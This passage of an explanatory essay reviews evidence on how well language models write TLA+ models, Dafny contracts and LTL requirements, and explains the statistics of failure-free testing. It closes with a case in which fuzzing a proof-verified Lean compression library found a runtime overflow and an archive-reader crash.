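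A language model also helps with the checking by matching the names in the TLA+ model to those in the logs and filling in templates for the properties. To test this step, the researchers took correct models of two systems and made ten versions with different names and levels of detail, all of which got full marks. This suggests that the checker doesn't penalise correct models for these differences, but the test didn't measure how often incorrect models pass.

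### Models from the textbook

Newer language models show the same gap. The benchmark's developers reran it in 2026, and SIGOPS, an association for operating systems research, published the results in *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*. The leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Nearly all of them did well on the simple locks, but some of their TLA+ models of the complex distributed systems wouldn't run, and those that did scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

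The article also explains many of the failures. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the servers elect a leader, and each one stores only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model kept the earlier votes too, as textbook models of voting often do, so it could count the same server twice and reach states that are impossible in ZooKeeper.

The same TLA+ model also rejected all messages from later election rounds. A ZooKeeper server routinely handles such a message by moving to the later round and then processing it. The developers call this pattern "textbook modeling". The language model had described how elections work in general, and only comparison with ZooKeeper's recorded behaviour revealed the error.

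Published examples make it harder to judge a language model's skill from exercises. The model can do well on a famous algorithm or game by recalling them, but no such examples exist for a company's own controller.

A low score can mislead too, because tools make a large difference. *Specula* (2026) describes an agent that writes TLA+ models of real code. The agent gets full marks on the SysMoBench benchmark and found 62 bugs in real systems, compared with 2 and 3 bugs for two simpler agents. The bugs are better evidence than the full marks, because other people can check them in the original code, whereas the same group built both the agent and the benchmark.

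The tasks are also easier than real work because the prompts include detailed modelling instructions. The prompt for Etcd Raft, for example, lists which actions the TLA+ model must include, which parts of the code to ignore and how the servers may change roles. A reviewer on the blog emptysqua.re doubts that he could write such good instructions without writing the model first. SIGOPS reports that coding agents such as Claude Code can now decide for themselves what to model, so the instructions may matter less than they did.

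The small size of the systems and programs tested remains a concern. According to emptysqua.re, the database MongoDB has half a million lines of code, about a hundred times as many as the largest system in the benchmark. The C programs in Wang and colleagues' study of faulty code average 33 lines.

### Functions that rely on each other

Real software consists of many parts that depend on each other's contracts. Suppose one function removes the negative numbers from a list and passes the rest to another, which takes their square roots and requires that none be negative. If the first function's postcondition says only that its output is no longer than its input, Dafny will accept that function by itself but reject the whole program, because it can't prove that the list meets the second function's precondition.

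Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, generated 400 Dafny programs with two to five functions each, removed the contracts and asked language models to write them again. On earlier benchmarks with single functions, more than 58% of the models' answers had passed verification. On the 300 programs in which each function passes its result to the next, the best model succeeded on 2%, even with eight attempts per program, and most models stayed below 1%. In an earlier version of the study, the best model's figure was 7%.

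Some decline is inevitable when every part has to be right. If each function independently had a 58% chance of success, about 20% of three-function programs and 7% of five-function programs would verify. The measured rate is lower still, so independent errors don't explain the whole decline. In the earlier version, Xu and colleagues found that the most common type of failure, at 39%, was a small flaw in one contract that broke the proofs of other functions.

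Even so, the comparison overstates the effect of combining functions. The researchers chose functions with complicated branching, and half of the programs need at least seven loop invariants. The tasks also differ, because DafnyBench, one of the single-function benchmarks, removes loop invariants and assertions, not contracts. A cleaner experiment would give the models the same functions one at a time. The earlier version tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models would probably do better.

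Programs like these do have an advantage for evaluation, because the proof fails if one function's postcondition is too weak to guarantee the next function's precondition. When a function stands alone, nothing depends on its postcondition. Even in these programs, a postcondition can be much weaker than intended. In the example above, the square roots only require a postcondition that no number in the output is negative, and a first function that always returned an empty list would meet it.

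Other measurements also show lower success rates on specifications of real systems than on exercises. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny exercises within eight attempts. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can prove or refute statements about TLA+ specifications of real systems. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, succeeded on 44.3% of these with three attempts at each, and its successful proofs averaged about 500 lines. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.9%.

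These two results come from different tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to realism. A comparison within one study is more reliable. Using the same three models and verifier throughout, Fan and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.4% over all their C functions but 12.3% for those that involve several threads running at once. Such functions are common in operating systems and controllers.

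### Requirements for aircraft and cars

Few studies check AI-written requirements for vehicles, aircraft, medical devices or industrial control. The systematic review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) counts only seven articles in all of software engineering that use language models to support formal verification beyond model checking.

The closest work concerns aerospace and similar fields. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) presents a system that translates software requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about what happens over time. A language model breaks each sentence into a tree of simpler parts, and an ordinary program checks the tree and turns it into a formula by fixed rules. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) also uses LTL, and *Grammar-Constrained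 Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) covers rules for safe operation. Comparable results for medical devices and industrial control are hard to find.

Suppose a requirement reads "If cabin pressure falls below the limit, the warning sounds within two seconds." A translation might be

G (low → F warning),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". This formula is too weak, because a warning an hour later would satisfy it. If the language model leaves the deadline out of the tree, the fixed rules will turn the incomplete tree into a perfectly grammatical formula. The rules prevent slips of notation, not omissions.

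If the researchers had an engineer's own formula, comparing it with the AI's would reveal the missing deadline. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes in the requirement itself, such as a deadline missing from the original sentence or a two-second limit that was too long. Accuracy on such a translation task therefore measures how well the AI transcribes requirements, not whether an aircraft that meets them is safe.

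### A thousand trials without a failure

Without a published success rate for their kind of system, developers have to test the artefact themselves. Suppose it fails on a random trial with probability *p*. The chance of *N* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same expression as for a missing game rule. This is never more than e^(−*pN*). If *p* were greater than ln(1/*δ*)/*N*, a run without failures would therefore have a probability below *δ*. So after *N* trials without a failure,

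*p* ≤ ln(1/*δ*)/*N* with confidence 1 − *δ*.

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(1/*δ*) is about 3. A thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. To show that it is at most one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

The bound on the failure rate holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a controller fails at every emergency stop, and emergency stops make up one in 10,000 test cases but one in 100 cases in use. The controller has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests. If it does, the developer concludes that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, when it is 1% in use.

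If developers know how far use can differ from the tests, they can correct the bound. Divide the cases into kinds, let *t*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ be the shares of kind *i* in testing and in use, and let *f*ᵢ be the failure rate for that kind. If no kind is more than *k* times as common in use as in testing, then

Σ *u*ᵢ*f*ᵢ ≤ *k* Σ *t*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

so the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in testing. In the example, *k* is about 100, which raises the bound from 0.3% to 30%. That is correct but not very useful. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín's game with secret numbers, the guessing stage is 65,536 times as common in skilled play as in random play, so his 2,000 random games gave no useful bound at all.

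If a kind of case never occurs in the tests, no value of *k* is large enough. An attacker creates the same problem by finding an input that fails and using it every time.

### Five assumptions

Random testing works well for games partly because games satisfy several assumptions that are easy to overlook.

The rules of chess are known, so an AI-written version can be checked against them. SysMoBench can use the running software as the reference instead, which makes sense when the aim is to describe that software. But a formal model that matches faulty software has the same faults, and a system that nobody has built yet can't produce recordings to check against. Nobody can yet write down the rule for a requirement such as "the assistant does not deceive".

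Trials also have to be quick. At 1,000 playouts per second, 3 million take 50 minutes, but 3 million one-minute tests of a physical machine would take almost six years.

In games, errors are usually visible, because a player with a wrong rule attempts illegal moves or loses more often than it should. The errors in Claude's model of ZooKeeper became visible only when the researchers compared it with recordings of the running system. Such a comparison can reveal errors only in the parts of a model that describe code that ran during the recording. In one of SIGOPS's tests, the recordings of a lock never included one of its actions, so the model of that action couldn't be checked. SysMoBench gives a separate result for each action, which at least makes this gap easy to notice.

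A game is a closed world, in which nothing happens that the rules don't mention. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this kind of world with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. When engineers verify a device driver, they can let its surroundings do anything the interface permits and still get useful results. For the car, it may be impossible to list everything that matters, and if the model of traffic allows every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports many collisions that would never happen. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Seshia and colleagues suggest that the car should monitor whether the assumptions hold while it is driving.

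Finally, a small average error is usually acceptable on a benchmark but often unacceptable in safety-relevant work. Lehrach and colleagues' backgammon program got 99.93% of moves right, yet the player that used it lost 185 of 200 games. The best TLA+ model of Etcd Raft in the first SysMoBench study satisfied 92% of the properties. That is a good score, but whether the model is useful for safety depends on which properties it failed.

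### A verified compression library

Proofs avoid some of these assumptions. A proof covers every allowed input, so its result doesn't depend on how common an input is in testing or in use. Engineers have used proofs to verify components that many other programs rely on, including the seL4 microkernel and CompCert, a compiler for C. These proofs took a lot of work, and CompCert's are about eight times as long as its code.

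AI can now do some of this work. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, together with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the steps of the compression method.

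In April 2026, a programmer tested the library by fuzzing, as To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes. He removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent running the tests wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the library 105 million times on unusual inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

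- **In Lean's runtime**, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. If *n* is close to 2^64, the largest number the computer can handle here, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may write far more than that. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- **In the part of lean-zip that reads archive files**, for which nobody had written a theorem. A file of 156 bytes can claim to contain several exabytes of data. The program tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

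The 105 million runs weren't independent trials, because a fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones. The inputs also don't resemble ordinary files. If the runs had been independent, the bound above would put the rate of memory faults in the verified code below one in 35 million. Random trials would be a poor substitute anyway, because they would rarely find a fault like the one in the runtime. Only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes make the sum wrap round, so a random size would trigger the fault about once in 10^18 attempts, but an attacker can write one of those sizes into a file.

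The absence of memory faults is also weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems, because Lean itself prevents most such faults by requiring a proof or a run-time check before a program reads from an array. The archive reader had no theorems, and its crash wasn't a memory fault in its own code either. CompCert provides a better test because researchers have checked it for wrongly compiled programs, which its proofs are supposed to rule out. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* describes a 2011 study in which researchers generated large numbers of C programs to find such errors in compilers. They found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, but found some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

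The lean-zip project is encouraging evidence that model skill carries over from exercises, because AI agents wrote and verified a working implementation of a widely used compression format. But one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Compression is also unusually easy to specify, since the format is public and decompression must return the original data.
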